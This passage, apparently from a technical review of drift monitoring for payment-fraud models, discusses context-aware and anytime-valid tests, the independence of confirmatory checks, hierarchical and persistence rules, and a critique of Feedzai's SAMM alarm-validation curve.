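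2. For each of these contexts, measure the difference between old and new records by maximum mean discrepancy, giving weight only to records with a similar context. Average the results.
3. Train a classifier to estimate, from the context alone, the probability that a record is new.
4. Mark records as old or new at random according to these probabilities, and recompute the average difference. Repeat this many times.
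5. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference exceeds the one in the real data.

Step 3 matters because an ordinary shuffle would spread the new records evenly over day and night, so last night's batch would look unusual by comparison.

Cobb and Van Looveren tried the context-aware test on artificial data in which only the range of contexts narrowed. Ordinary two-sample tests gave far too many false alarms even when the narrowing was slight, while the context-aware test kept to its intended false-alarm rate. Matching by subsampling also worked well in this simple case, but it detected real changes less often than the context-aware test. Subsampling no longer kept to its intended rate in a harder test, where the context was an image classifier's predicted probabilities for six groups of objects.

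The method is designed to ignore changes in the context. If the fraud team names the time of day as context, a doubling of night-time payments will not raise an alarm as long as they resemble earlier night-time payments. The reference data must also include every context that occurs now, so a company in its first year cannot use the method to allow for Christmas, because it has no data from an earlier one.

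### Records that resemble their neighbours

The calculations so far assume independent records, but payments often come in clusters. Suppose a ticket shop opens sales for a concert, and the company receives payments in groups of ten near-identical ones. Then 500 payments carry only about as much information as 50 independent ones, and the expected PSI with ten bins is 0.18 instead of 0.018.

More often, the similarity fades gradually over time. If neighbouring values have correlation ρ, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, the variance of an average over many records is about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the records were independent. When ρ is 0.5, this ratio is 3, and a test of averages designed for a 5% false-alarm rate actually has a rate of 26%.

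*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) shows that the order of records can strongly affect drift alarms. The researchers set alarm thresholds on shuffled data, in which neighbouring records are unrelated, and then ran the detectors on real streams in their original order. On two of the streams, between 68% and 99% of runs raised an alarm although the researchers had introduced no change. Adjusting for the dependence between neighbouring records removed some of these alarms, and the researchers attribute the rest to real drift already in the streams. Setting the thresholds on data in the original order removed the false alarms, but the detectors then missed almost every change the researchers introduced.

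Explicitly modeling the dependence between successive values helps. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) does this for network traffic data by predicting each value from the preceding ones. The resulting detector found more changes than one that assumed independent noise and used a stricter threshold to limit false alarms.

Many benchmarks cannot show whether correlation between successive records causes false alarms. *CaDrift* (2026) tested three popular generators of artificial data streams, RandomRBF, SEA and Sine, and found no such correlation in any of them. A low false-alarm rate on these streams is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on a live payment stream.

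### Tests that allow continuous checking

The Bonferroni correction requires knowing the number of tests in advance, but monitoring has no planned end. An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm guarantee however often the team inspects the data. The usual way to build one is to bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed.

For each new payment, the system measures how unusual it is, for example by its distance from the most similar earlier payments. It then computes a conformal p-value, which is the share of payments so far that are at least as unusual, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, the new payment is equally likely to rank anywhere among the payments so far, so the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

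Now imagine a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets on each p-value before seeing it. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use bets that multiply the gambler's wealth M by

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1 the gambler bets on low p-values, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the multiplier averages exactly 1, and no strategy can be expected to make money. But suppose payments become so unusual that all p-values fall between 0 and 0.5. The wealth then typically grows by about 24% with each payment, and passes 20 euros after about 14 payments.

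Ville's inequality limits how often a gambler can get rich in a fair game:

P(Mₜ/M₀ ≥ c at any time t) ≤ 1/c

To see why, suppose many gamblers start with 1 euro each and stop as soon as they have c euros. The game is fair, so their average wealth stays at 1 euro. If more than 1/c of them reached c euros, their money alone would bring the average above 1 euro, since nobody's wealth can fall below zero. A team that raises an alarm at 20 euros therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm, even if it checks after every payment for years. With the daily test at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm within a month was 79%.

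A team can run several bets at once by raising the limit for each. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) runs two bets and doubles the limit for each from 20 to 40 euros to keep a 5% guarantee. With fourteen features, each limit would be 280 euros. Because wealth grows exponentially after a change, reaching 280 euros takes only about 1.9 times as long as reaching 20.

A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimates. It is a series of intervals, one for each moment, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. One can build it by betting against every possible value and keeping the values whose bets have never reached 20 euros. The fraud team could use a confidence sequence to follow the share of held payments and raise an alarm when the interval no longer includes last month's share. Ordinary 95% intervals are narrower, but their guarantee holds for only one look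 at the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to track a model's error, which requires labels.

Oda's betting monitor, which has such a guarantee, took 20% longer to detect changes than repeated ordinary tests. In a separate comparison on clear-cut cases, it took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long. The guarantee covers only the period up to the first alarm. A team that resets the monitor after each alarm and wants a 5% limit over its whole lifetime has to divide that 5% among the successive periods. Oda suggests making each period's share inversely proportional to the square of its number, which would allow about 3.0% for the first period, 0.8% for the second and 0.3% for the third.

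More importantly, conformal bets assume that the order of the records carries no information unless something has changed. Daily cycles and clusters of similar payments break this assumption, so nightfall or a concert sale can cause a false alarm. Oda's monitor raised no false alarms on artificial streams, but these included SEA-style streams, a type that *CaDrift* found to have no correlation between successive records.

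Prinster and colleagues also use a weaker guarantee that allows faster detection. A gambler who bets through a long quiet period may lose most of the money and need time to win it back once a change comes. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure starts a new bet at every record and raises an alarm when the combined wealth reaches c, so on average at least c records pass before the first false alarm. In their experiments, with c set to 20,000, the procedure shortened the detection delay by 11 to 18%. At a company with 100,000 daily payments, that setting would permit about five false alarms a day. Allowing only one a year would require a c of 36.5 million.

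### WATCH and its need for labels

WATCH, the monitoring system of Prinster and colleagues, runs two bets side by side. One needs only the inputs. The other, the main monitor, scores each input together with its label, for instance by the gap between the model's prediction and the correct answer. It can process a payment only once the label arrives, which may take four months for the fraud team.

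At first the main monitor gives all earlier records equal weight. Once the input-only bet has grown enough to indicate that the inputs have shifted, the system estimates how much more or less common each kind of input has become and reweights the earlier records to match the new mix. If the main monitor's bet still succeeds, either the relation between inputs and labels has changed or the inputs have shifted too far for reweighting to work. The first explanation is more likely if the input-only bet has not indicated a shift.

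Prinster and colleagues tested this on 3,000 records from a US survey of medical spending, shifting the mix of respondents after the 500th record. The shift was benign, since the model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended. A standard bet on inputs and labels raised an alarm, but the reweighted one did not. When they changed the relation between inputs and labels instead, the bets detected it after 115 to 192 records on average across three datasets. Tests that track the model's error needed 475 to 813 records with the same 1% limit on false alarms.

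The team cannot be this selective while labels are missing. It can still run the input-only bet, which limits chance alarms, but that bet cannot separate benign shifts from harmful ones. In the survey data, it also grew large under the benign shift.

Even with labels, the reweighted monitor's guarantee depends on two conditions that may fail in practice. The estimated weights must be exactly right, and a new record can depend on the earlier ones but must not depend on their order. Prinster and colleagues added the second condition after finding a counterexample to their original theorem. Oda rebuilt WATCH and found that the reweighted monitor raised false alarms on two of five unchanged streams, at every threshold tried up to 10,000. This is a small test by the developer of a competing method, but it suggests that errors in the weights can cause alarms. The input-only bet, which doesn't use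 these weights, did better in Oda's tests and recognised a shift in the inputs within 55 to 103 records.

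## What makes a check independent of the alarm

A team that doubts an alarm usually runs a second test. The value of that test depends on how often it would confirm a false alarm. Take the bank that monitors 100 models and gets 575 alarms. Only 80 of them, or 14%, follow a real change in the data. The likelihood ratio of a check compares how readily it confirms true and false alarms:

LR = P(confirmed | alarm, change) / P(confirmed | alarm, no change)

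Both probabilities apply only to cases where the alarm has already gone off. If the check confirms 80% of true alarms and 5% of false ones, its likelihood ratio is 16. Multiplying the odds that an alarm is true by this ratio gives the odds after a confirmation. Here the odds rise from 80/495, about 0.16, to 2.6, so about 72% of confirmed alarms are true. The check confirms 64 of the 80 true alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones.

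If the bank reruns the same test on the same records instead, it confirms all 575 alarms. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the share of true alarms stays at 14%.

The check raises the share of real changes among the alarms the bank acts on, but it also rejects some real ones. The detector alone catches 80 of 100 changes, and only 64 of those also pass the check. The other 16 are among the 486 alarms that the bank dismisses, so about 3% of dismissed alarms are real.

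Doctors face the same trade-off when they follow up a positive screening test. Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, derives how many positive results in a row a diagnosis needs:

n = ln(target odds / initial odds) / ln(LR)

If the data change on 1% of days and every test has a likelihood ratio of 16, being 95% certain of a change takes three positive results (2.7, rounded up). An alarm confirmed by two other tests is correct 98% of the time, but requiring all three to be positive detects only 51% of changes.

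These calculations assume that the check is independent of the alarm. The mistake behind a false alarm must not make the check more likely to report a change than it would be on any other day without one. Balayla warns that repeating a test under the same conditions may not meet this requirement, and prefers a different test where one exists.

### How shared errors weaken a check

Two tests can share some of their errors without being identical. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives formulas that add a covariance term for the overlap. If both tests have the false-alarm rate α, and their results on days without a change have correlation ρ, then

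P(both raise a false alarm) = α² + ρ · α(1 − α)

The same formula gives the joint detection rate, with the detection rate in place of α. For the bank's 575 alarms, with the same correlation on days with and without a change, the results are:

| Correlation | True alarms confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Likelihood ratio | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 25 | 16 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 66 | 72 | 5.7 | 48% |
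| 0.3 | 69 | 166 | 2.6 | 29% |
| 1 | 80 | 495 | 1 | 14% |

A correlation of 0.1 between two tests nearly triples the number of confirmed false alarms, because independent tests would both raise a false alarm on only 0.25% of days. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) explain in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that when a diagnosis requires two positive results, a positive correlation raises joint detection but also makes the pair more likely to misdiagnose healthy patients.

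A team can measure how much the two tests' false alarms overlap by running both tests on windows that it knows to be unchanged, such as random draws from the reference data. In 1,000 such windows, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 50 false alarms, and an independent check with the same rate confirms two or three of them. If the check confirms 15, the two tests share errors.

### Where independence can come from

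Later records are the most obvious source of an independent check. If an unusual sample caused Monday's alarm, Tuesday's payments are a new sample. But both comparisons may use the same reference window, and if that window is unrepresentative, Tuesday's payments will differ from it too. For a test of averages at the 5% level, with a reference window no larger than each target window, Tuesday's test confirms about 18% of Monday's false alarms instead of 5%. With a reference window ten times as large, the figure falls to 5.4%. A similar problem arises when payments made close together resemble each other, since an unusual hour may carry over into the next. Balayla recommends leaving time between medical tests for this reason.

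If waiting is impractical, the team can split the target window at random before looking at it, then use one half to raise alarms and the other to check them. This fails when near-identical payments come in clusters. A random split would put ticket purchases from the same concert sale in both halves, so the team should assign whole clusters, such as all payments from one shop, to one half or the other.

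Splitting also wastes data. Suppose a test on the full window detects a shift 80% of the time, and the reference window is very large. The same test on half the records detects the shift 51% of the time, and the tests on the two halves both detect it only 26% of the time. A single test on the full window, with a threshold strict enough to match the two tests' combined false-alarm rate of 0.25%, would detect it 41% of the time. For a question fixed in advance, a stricter threshold on the full window is therefore better than a split.

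A different signal helps check an alarm only if the same chance event doesn't affect both. The fraud model computes its scores from the inputs, so a chance surplus of large foreign payments can shift both the inputs and the scores. The number of customers who phone about a blocked card depends less on the inputs, but the scores still affect it because the company uses them to decide which payments to hold.

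Running a different method on the same records is an even weaker check. For example, a surplus of high scores raises both the PSI and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnostic tests in animals, notes that tests built on similar principles tend to make the same errors.

A very different method may instead reject true alarms. In Singh's simulation, maximum mean discrepancy missed the 20-year shift in ages that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test usually caught. A team that used maximum mean discrepancy, with Singh's settings, to check alarms from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would have dismissed every true alarm. The classifier test would have confirmed about half of them at best.

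Knowledge from outside the data, such as a calendar of sales or a log of software releases, does not depend on which payments fell in the window. But an analyst who looks for an explanation after the alarm will usually find one. Suppose something notable happens on 30% of days, and the analyst accepts any event within two days of the alarm. Then 83% of false alarms will have a matching event. Even if every real change had one, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2. The ratio is higher if the team accepts only a specific match, such as a release that altered the country field coinciding with a shift in that field alone.

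Whether a check is independent also depends on which mistake the team is worried about. If a faulty feed fills a field with zeros, checking later records, checking a held-out half of the data and running a different test will all confirm that the recorded data changed, but the team could still wrongly conclude that its customers changed.

### Why a feature that moved needs new data

Suppose none of 14 independent features has changed. The team picks the one that appears to have moved most and tests it on the same records at the 5% level. The test comes out significant 51% of the time, because the team has in effect run all 14 tests and reported the smallest p-value. If the team chose the feature because its own alarm fired, rerunning the alarm's test on the same records is certain to confirm the alarm.

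The team can solve this problem by choosing the feature on one half of the window and testing it on the held-out half, where an unchanged feature has only a 5% chance of a significant result. A Bonferroni correction also works, and it keeps all the records. If an ordinary test on the whole window would detect a shift 80% of the time, the held-out test detects it 51% of the time and the corrected test 46%. The 51% applies only when the team has chosen the right feature from the first half.

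Splitting the data is most useful when nobody can count the comparisons. An analyst may browse histograms, combine two categories and notice that night-time payments from new cards look odd. A Bonferroni correction would require the number of patterns the analyst could have noticed, which is unknown, but testing the pattern on held-out records does not.

Detector thresholds need separate data for a similar reason. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) sets them on data that the prediction model was not trained on, since a model's errors on its own training data are usually too small. The operator decides how many false alarms are acceptable on this fault-free dataset. The procedure removes that many of the highest peaks in the drift signal and uses the highest remaining value as the threshold.

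### Hierarchical change-detection tests

A hierarchical change-detection test automates the second look. Alippi, Boracchi and Roveri (2016), in *Hierarchical Change-Detection Tests*, combine a fast first layer, which examines every record, with a slower second layer that runs only after an alarm. One of their versions works as follows:

1. Set up the first layer on a training sequence recorded under stable conditions.
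2. Cut the incoming data into short blocks and compute the average and a transformed variance of each.
3. After each block, compute a confidence interval for the long-run level of each quantity. Raise an alarm when the newest interval has no value in common with all the earlier ones.
4. After an alarm, join the training sequence to the most recent records and estimate when the change began.
5. Compare the blocks before and after that moment with Hotelling's T-square test, which tests both quantities at once.
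6. If the difference is significant, confirm the alarm and set up the first layer again on the records since the change. Otherwise discard the alarm and restart the first layer with its original settings.

The second layer must be able to detect every kind of change that the first can. If the first layer responds to shifts in the average and the second tests only the variance, the second will reject true alarms.

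Alippi and colleagues tried this version on 1,000 sequences of light measurements from an industrial X-ray machine, with six abrupt changes in each. They compared it with a version that confirmed every alarm automatically:

| | With validation | Without validation |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1.6–2.9% | 10.7–13.0% |
| Missed changes | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.4% |
| Average delay, in measurements | 227–247 | 227–247 |

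The ranges cover the six changes. Validation had almost no downside here, but the researchers had selected sequences with large changes, in which the average moved by 1.4 to 2 standard deviations.

Validation made their earlier version miss more small changes. Alippi, Boracchi and Roveri (2011) simulated 250 sequences of 60,000 values, and validation at the 5% level reduced false alarms from 35.2% to 4.4%. But it raised missed changes from 0% to 10% for an abrupt shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, and from 2.8% to 38.8% when the same shift built up slowly. They conclude that the increase in missed changes is negligible, which is true for the larger shifts but not for these. A fraud team that worries about slow drift should not dismiss an alarm because a test of this kind rejected it.

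The X-ray results also show that the two layers share errors. Validation cut false alarms to between 14% and 25% of their previous number, although the second test's nominal error rate was 5%. Some of the remaining false alarms may be new ones that the first layer raised after a restart. But Alippi and colleagues point out that the second test receives only data that the first layer has already flagged as unusual, so the 5% rate no longer applies.

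Li (2017), in *A Two-stage Online Monitoring Procedure for High-Dimensional Data Streams*, accounts for this kind of selection. The first stage tests whether any of many data streams has changed, and the second looks for the streams that did. Li sets the second stage's threshold conditional on the first stage having raised an alarm. A fraud team could do the same by simulation, drawing 20,000 unchanged windows, keeping the roughly 1,000 that trigger a false alarm, and setting the check's threshold so that only 5% of those exceed it.

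This corrects the error rate but adds no information to the check. In another experiment, Alippi and colleagues used a CUSUM test as the first layer. This test adds up evidence for a change record by record, and they gave it the exact distributions before and after the change. The second layer never rejected an alarm and brought no improvement. Validation did help two detectors that were not given the distributions, and changing the first layer's threshold alone could not match the gain.

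A second layer cannot recover a change that the first has missed. Yu, Wang and Príncipe (2018) note in *Request-and-Reverify* that the first layer sets an upper limit on the two layers' combined false-alarm rate and a lower limit on their combined rate of missed changes. The first layer should therefore be sensitive, even if it raises many false alarms. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* recommends the same order for disease testing, with a sensitive test for everyone, followed by a more specific and possibly more expensive test for those who test positive.

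### Waiting to see whether the change persists

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several detections in a row. *Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines* (2025) uses one to warn of slugs, large surges of liquid in a pipe. A counter goes up by one with each positive detection and resets to zero after a negative one. The system sends an alert when the counter reaches a set number, so raising that number reduces false alarms but delays the alert.

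Requiring an alarm to persist checks it against later records, and this works best when chance errors do not carry over from one window to the next. *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026) requires a detection to last for two windows. On simulated signals, its detector found 91.54% of drifts, with a false-alarm rate of 1.23%. The simulated noise was independent from one moment to the next, which favours such a rule. The rule helps less for a fraud team that tests the past seven days of payments every morning, because successive windows share six days. With a very large reference window, about half of the team's chance alarms would persist to the next morning.

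Waiting need not make detection slower overall, because the rule permits a lower threshold. Klein (2000), in *Two Alternatives to the Shewhart X Control Chart*, compares two rules for a series of independent measurements. One raises an alarm when a single point lies more than 3 standard deviations from the normal average, the other when two successive points lie more than 1.78 standard deviations away on the same side. Both raise a false alarm once every 370 points on average. The average number of points until a lasting shift triggers an alarm is:

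| Size of shift, in standard deviations | One point beyond 3 | Two points beyond 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 26 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The two-point rule detects small shifts faster but large ones more slowly, because it can't respond to the first point alone. A team that adds a persistence rule but keeps its old threshold gets the delay without the faster detection of small shifts.

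Klein's comparison covers only shifts that last. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to monitoring the reliability of online services, describes a service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten. A rule that requires ten minutes of continuous failure never raises an alert for this service. Google advises against such rules and recommends requiring a high error rate over both a long and a short window, for example the past hour and the past five minutes. The long window filters out brief failures but still adds up repeated ones, and the short window ends the alert soon after the errors stop. The two windows are not independent checks, because the long one contains the short one.

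Suppose 30 of the bank's 100 changes last only a day, and the bank waits for a second alarm the next day before confirming the first. If the two days' errors are independent, it confirms 46 changes instead of 64, and the share of confirmed alarms that are true falls from 72% to 65%. An attack that ends overnight is still a real change, and the fraud may already have cost the company money. It is therefore better to record an alarm that fails a persistence test as unconfirmed rather than false, and to keep the payments behind it to compare with their labels later.

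## Testing an alarm by removing the records behind it

An operator can also test an alarm by looking for the records that caused it and removing them. If a few hundred payments account for the whole drift signal, removing them should bring the signal back to normal. SAMM, a monitoring system for payment fraud, includes this test in every alarm report. Pinto and colleagues developed SAMM at Feedzai, a fraud-detection software company, to catch changes that happen within hours or days, long before labels arrive.

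### How SAMM raises an alarm

After every payment, SAMM compares the fraud model's scores in two windows. The target window holds the latest half-day's worth of payments, based on average daily volume, and the reference window holds the three days' worth before that. At a company with 100,000 payments a day, these are 50,000 and 300,000 payments. Pinto and colleagues fixed the number of payments rather than hours because windows with fewer payments give noisier signals, so values from quiet and busy periods would not be comparable.

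The drift signal is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two histograms of scores. SAMM uses logarithms to base 2, so the signal runs from 0 for identical histograms to 1 for histograms with no overlap. SAMM can miss slow drift because the reference window moves with the target. Comparing half a day with three full days could also cause an alarm every night, but Pinto and colleagues report that their data did not have this problem.

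The threshold is the 95th percentile of all signal values so far. Storing millions of values would take too much memory, so an algorithm called SPEAR keeps only the edges of a fixed number of bins, each meant to hold the same number of past values. When a new value makes the counts unequal, SPEAR moves the edges to even them out again. It then gets the percentile from the edges.

This kind of threshold largely determines how often alarms occur. Even if the stream never changes, about 5% of signal values lie above their own 95th percentile. A SAMM alarm therefore means that the scores differ more than usual, which is weaker evidence of a change than a small p-value.

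### Ranking the payments

After an alarm, SAMM trains a second model to distinguish target payments from reference payments. This adapts the classifier test of Lopez-Paz and Oquab to a different use. The model consists of 50 small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its inputs are each payment's features and fraud-model score. It gives every target payment an alarm score, with higher scores for payments that look less like the reference. The report lists the 100 payments with the highest alarm scores and the features that best separate the target window from the reference window.

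SAMM leaves out features that merely track time, such as a running transaction number. It finds them as follows:

1. Take about 1,000 evenly spaced records from an initial period.
2. Compute the maximal information coefficient between the feature and time. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and also detects relationships that are not straight lines.
3. Shuffle the feature's values 60 times and recompute the coefficient each time.
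4. Exclude the feature if its real coefficient is higher than all 60 shuffled ones.

A feature unrelated to time has a 1 in 61 chance of beating all 60 shuffles, so a dataset with 213 such features would lose three or four by chance, on average.

Even after the obvious time trackers are removed, the remaining features of payment data can indicate when a payment took place. In *TEDD*, another Feedzai project, Pereira, Laraña and colleagues (2020) trained a model to estimate a payment's time from its other features, using a public dataset of 590,540 card payments spread over six months. Without the timestamp and the transaction number, the model still explained 44% of the variance in time. A classifier that can separate old payments from new ones may therefore have found nothing unusual.

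### The validation curve and the AUC

The validation curve shows how the signal changes as payments are removed from the target window. SAMM removes the k payments with the highest alarm scores, recomputes the signal against the full reference window, and repeats this for larger k. A second curve shows the signal after removing k target payments at random. In a true alarm, removing the highest-scoring payments should lower the signal much faster than random removal does. In a false alarm, Pinto and colleagues expect it to lower the signal no faster.

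They compared alarms with "valleys", moments when the signal is close to zero. In the valley they show, removing the top-ranked payments did not lower the signal. They call this one of their most important ways of telling true alarms from false ones.

Their other check measures how well a model can separate the two windows. They divide the payments into five parts, train the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. They then average the AUC across the five tests. AUC is the probability that a random target payment gets a higher alarm score than a random reference payment, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Models for valleys usually scored close to 0.5, while models for alarms typically scored higher.

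### The expert trial

Pinto and colleagues had no reliable record of past anomalies to check the alarms against, so they asked data scientists who worked with the data daily. Dataset A came from an on-demand mobility company with three regions, and dataset B from an online merchant with two. The five regional datasets cover seven months or more and contain over 22 million payments.

For each region, two data scientists rated ten reports each, 100 in total. A random draw decided whether a report described an alarm or a valley, which gave 52 alarms and 48 valleys. The experts answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

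1. How sure are you that this is a true alarm?
2. How clearly can you see a pattern in the listed payments?
3. How sure are you that this is a true alarm, now that you have seen the validation curve?

The table gives the p-values for the hypothesis that alarms and valleys get equally high ratings:

| | All reports | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (true alarm?) | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.370 |
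| Question 2 (clear pattern?) | 0.220 | 0.037 | 0.822 |
| Question 3 (true alarm, with curve?) | 0.000056 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

The experts answered question 1 before seeing the curve, so the result is modest evidence that the reports contain something experts recognise. Overall, they did not see clearer patterns in alarms than in valleys, and some said afterwards that they had been short of time.

Question 3 has by far the smallest p-value, but it is not independent evidence. The validation curve starts at the height of the alarm's signal, and Pinto and colleagues had already used that height to sort the reports into alarms and valleys. A curve for an alarm starts high and can fall, while a curve for a valley starts near zero. An expert could therefore tell the two apart from the plot without learning whether the payments had changed.

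Pinto and colleagues suspect that dataset B did worse because many of its alarms were false. They had been told to expect more anomalies there, so they lowered the threshold to the 85th percentile. A new fraud model went into operation during the period. This briefly pushed the signal above 0.01 in one of the two regions, and then the signal settled below its earlier level. The 85th-percentile threshold roughly matched the 95th percentile of the later period, so it was probably too low for the earlier one. Dataset B also supplied only 40 of the 100 reports, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

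If this explanation is right, it weakens the case for the validation curve. Before seeing the curve, the experts rated dataset B's alarms about the same as its valleys (p = 0.370), but afterwards they rated the alarms clearly higher (p = 0.006). The curve may have helped them recognise the true alarms among the 40 reports, but it may equally have made them more confident in false ones.

### How a chance alarm passes the test

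Suppose 10% of the payments in a very large reference window have high scores. The target window holds 100 payments from the same distribution, but by chance 18 of them have high scores. About 1% of such windows would have 18 or more. For simplicity, the second model's only input is whether a payment's score is high.

Because high scores are more common in the target window, the model ranks the payments with those scores at the top. Removing eight of them leaves 10 high scores among 92 payments, or 10.9%, and the signal falls from 0.0097 to 0.0001. Removing eight payments at random leaves the share of high scores at 18% on average, so the signal hardly changes. The validation curve looks the way Pinto and colleagues expect for a true alarm, even though nothing has changed.

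| High scores among 100 target payments | Signal | Signal after removing the top eight |
|---|---|---|
| 18, because of a fraud attack | 0.0097 | 0.0001 |
| 18, by chance | 0.0097 | 0.0001 |
| 10, as in a valley | 0 | cannot fall |
| 4, because a high-risk shop has left | 0.0103 | 0.0089 |

In this example, the attack and the chance surplus produce the same curve, so the test has a likelihood ratio of 1 and cannot distinguish between them. Valleys have no surplus to remove, so they do not reveal the problem.

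The last row shows the opposite error, where a real change can look like a false alarm. When payments are missing from the target window, removing others barely helps. To get from 4% back to 10%, the team would have to delete 60 of the 96 low-scoring payments, so the curve can be almost flat.

Chance fluctuations can still cause alarms in SAMM's far larger windows, because the threshold adapts to the size of the signal. In the larger region of dataset B, half a day is about 20,000 payments. If payments are independent, a chance rise from 10% to 18% is practically impossible in a window of that size. In a stream that never changes, the alarms come from small fluctuations, such as 2,080 high scores among 20,000 payments when 2,000 are expected. A surplus at least this large occurs in about 3% of windows. Removing 89 of the high-scoring payments cancels it, and the curve again falls to almost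 zero.

The curve is still useful for checking the explanation of an alarm. If removing the listed payments leaves the signal as high as before, those payments did not cause it, and an analyst would waste time studying them. This could happen if the second model had separated the windows by a feature unrelated to the scores.

### Why a removable set always exists

In *Comprehensible Counterfactual Explanation on Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test*, Cong, Chu and colleagues (2020) developed MOCHE, a more exact removal method. When a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects a difference between two windows, MOCHE finds the smallest set of target records whose removal makes the test pass.

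They prove that such a set exists for every failed test at a significance level of 2/e² (about 27%) or lower, which includes all the usual levels. The test rejects when the largest gap between the two curves, D, exceeds

c · √((n + m) / (n · m))

where n and m are the numbers of reference and target records, and c is at least 1 at these significance levels. If only one target record is left, m = 1 and the limit is at least √((n + 1) / n), which is more than 1. D can never exceed 1, so the test passes. Somewhere between removing nothing and removing all but one record, there must be a smallest set that works. The proof does not depend on whether the distribution changed, so the existence of such a set is no evidence that an alarm is true. Its size mostly reflects how far the signal exceeded the threshold.

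The set of records to remove is usually not unique. Cong and colleagues compared the ages of 2,175 people reported with COVID-19 in British Columbia in August 2020 with those of 3,375 people reported in September. Removing 291 of the September cases made the test pass. An official who prefers explanations from populous regions gets 291 people who all live in the Fraser health region, while one who prefers explanations involving older patients gets a different 291. Both sets fit the data equally well, so which one the official sees depends on those preferences.

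Removing records can even make two samples match better than two untouched samples from the same distribution would. In *Similarity of samples and trimming*, Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2012) studied the effect of removing the records that do most to keep two samples apart. Two untouched samples of n records from the same distribution typically differ by an amount proportional to 1/√n. If an analyst removes more records than the real difference requires, the distance between the trimmed samples shrinks faster than that as n grows.

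Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues turn this effect into a test. The analyst first decides what share α of the data may differ, then removes that share from each sample, choosing the records whose removal brings the two samples closest together. If the remaining distance is suspiciously small, the real difference was probably no larger than α. The threshold for "suspiciously small" comes from a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing data. Because the test allows a set share of records to differ, a fraud team could use it to dismiss small changes. In the simulations, unusual records were harder to detect when they lay within the normal range of values than when they lay outside it.

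### Repairs that work and repairs that don't

A natural fix is to train the second model on different payments from the ones it ranks. Pinto and colleagues describe no such separation for the validation curve. Without it, if there are hundreds of features and the window is small, the model could memorise accidental details of the target payments and use those details to rank them.

Splitting the target window after the alarm stops the model from memorising the payments it ranks, but it does not reveal whether the alarm arose by chance. In the example, each half of the window has about nine high scores among 50 payments. A model trained on one half also ranks the high-scoring payments in the other half at the top. Removing four of them leaves five among 46, or 10.9%, the same share as without the split. Both halves contain the surplus because the team split the window after noticing it.

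Cross-validated AUC has the same weakness. Every fifth of the target window contains about 18% high scores, so a model that has learned to look for them also succeeds on payments it has not seen. For a feature with only two values, the AUC is

½ + ½ · (target share − reference share)

which here gives 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.18 − 0.10) = 0.54. A real attack can produce exactly the same figure. If eight of the 100 target payments come from a fraudulent shop that never appears in the reference window, and the other 92 look normal, the model can recognise the eight perfectly, but the AUC is still only 0.54.

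Groups of similar payments make the AUC even less reliable. SAMM's target window covers a short, unbroken period, so a card used ten times in one morning may appear in several of the five parts. The model can then recognise the card instead of a change in the data. Keeping all of a card's or shop's payments in the same part avoids this, as with any split.

New payments give a much better test. The team trains the second model on the alarm window and keeps it fixed. It then picks an alarm score exceeded by 10% of the reference payments that the model has not seen, and counts how many of the next 100 payments exceed that score. If nothing has changed, 16 or more will exceed it only 4% of the time. If the true share has risen to 18%, 16 or more will exceed it about 74% of the time. A count of 16 or more therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 18, compared with 1 for the removal curve. The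 model's ranking helps because it reduces hundreds of possible patterns to a single prediction that new data can refute. If the attack has already ended, the test fails even though the alarm was true.

When new payments are not available, the team can shuffle the existing ones to estimate how easily chance could have produced the signal. The team pools the target and reference payments, splits them at random into two windows of the original sizes, and recomputes the signal. In the example, where the signal comes from a surplus of high scores, roughly 1% of shuffles would produce a signal as high as the real one. This gives SAMM a p-value, which its threshold does not provide. For the large windows of dataset B, the formula given earlier for the expected PSI implies a chance signal of about 0.0001 with ten bins. The peak above 0.01 when the new model went into operation was about a hundred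 times as high. Shuffling single payments breaks up groups and mixes day with night, so grouping or time of day could still be the cause of a low p-value.

Shuffling can also supply better controls for an expert trial. Among 5,000 shuffles, about 50 would produce a signal large enough to occur by chance only 1% of the time. Because these alarms come from shuffles, they are due to chance, but SAMM could still generate a full report on each, including a steeply falling validation curve. If experts rate real alarms higher without knowing which ones are real, they must be responding to something other than the size of the signal.

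The experts could also compare alarms that barely crossed the threshold with windows that barely missed it. The two groups have almost the same signal, so a validation curve should look similar for both. If the experts' ratings are also similar, the threshold does little to separate true alarms from false ones. The windows that missed the threshold are less clear-cut controls than shuffles, because some may contain a real change.

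### What Feedzai did next

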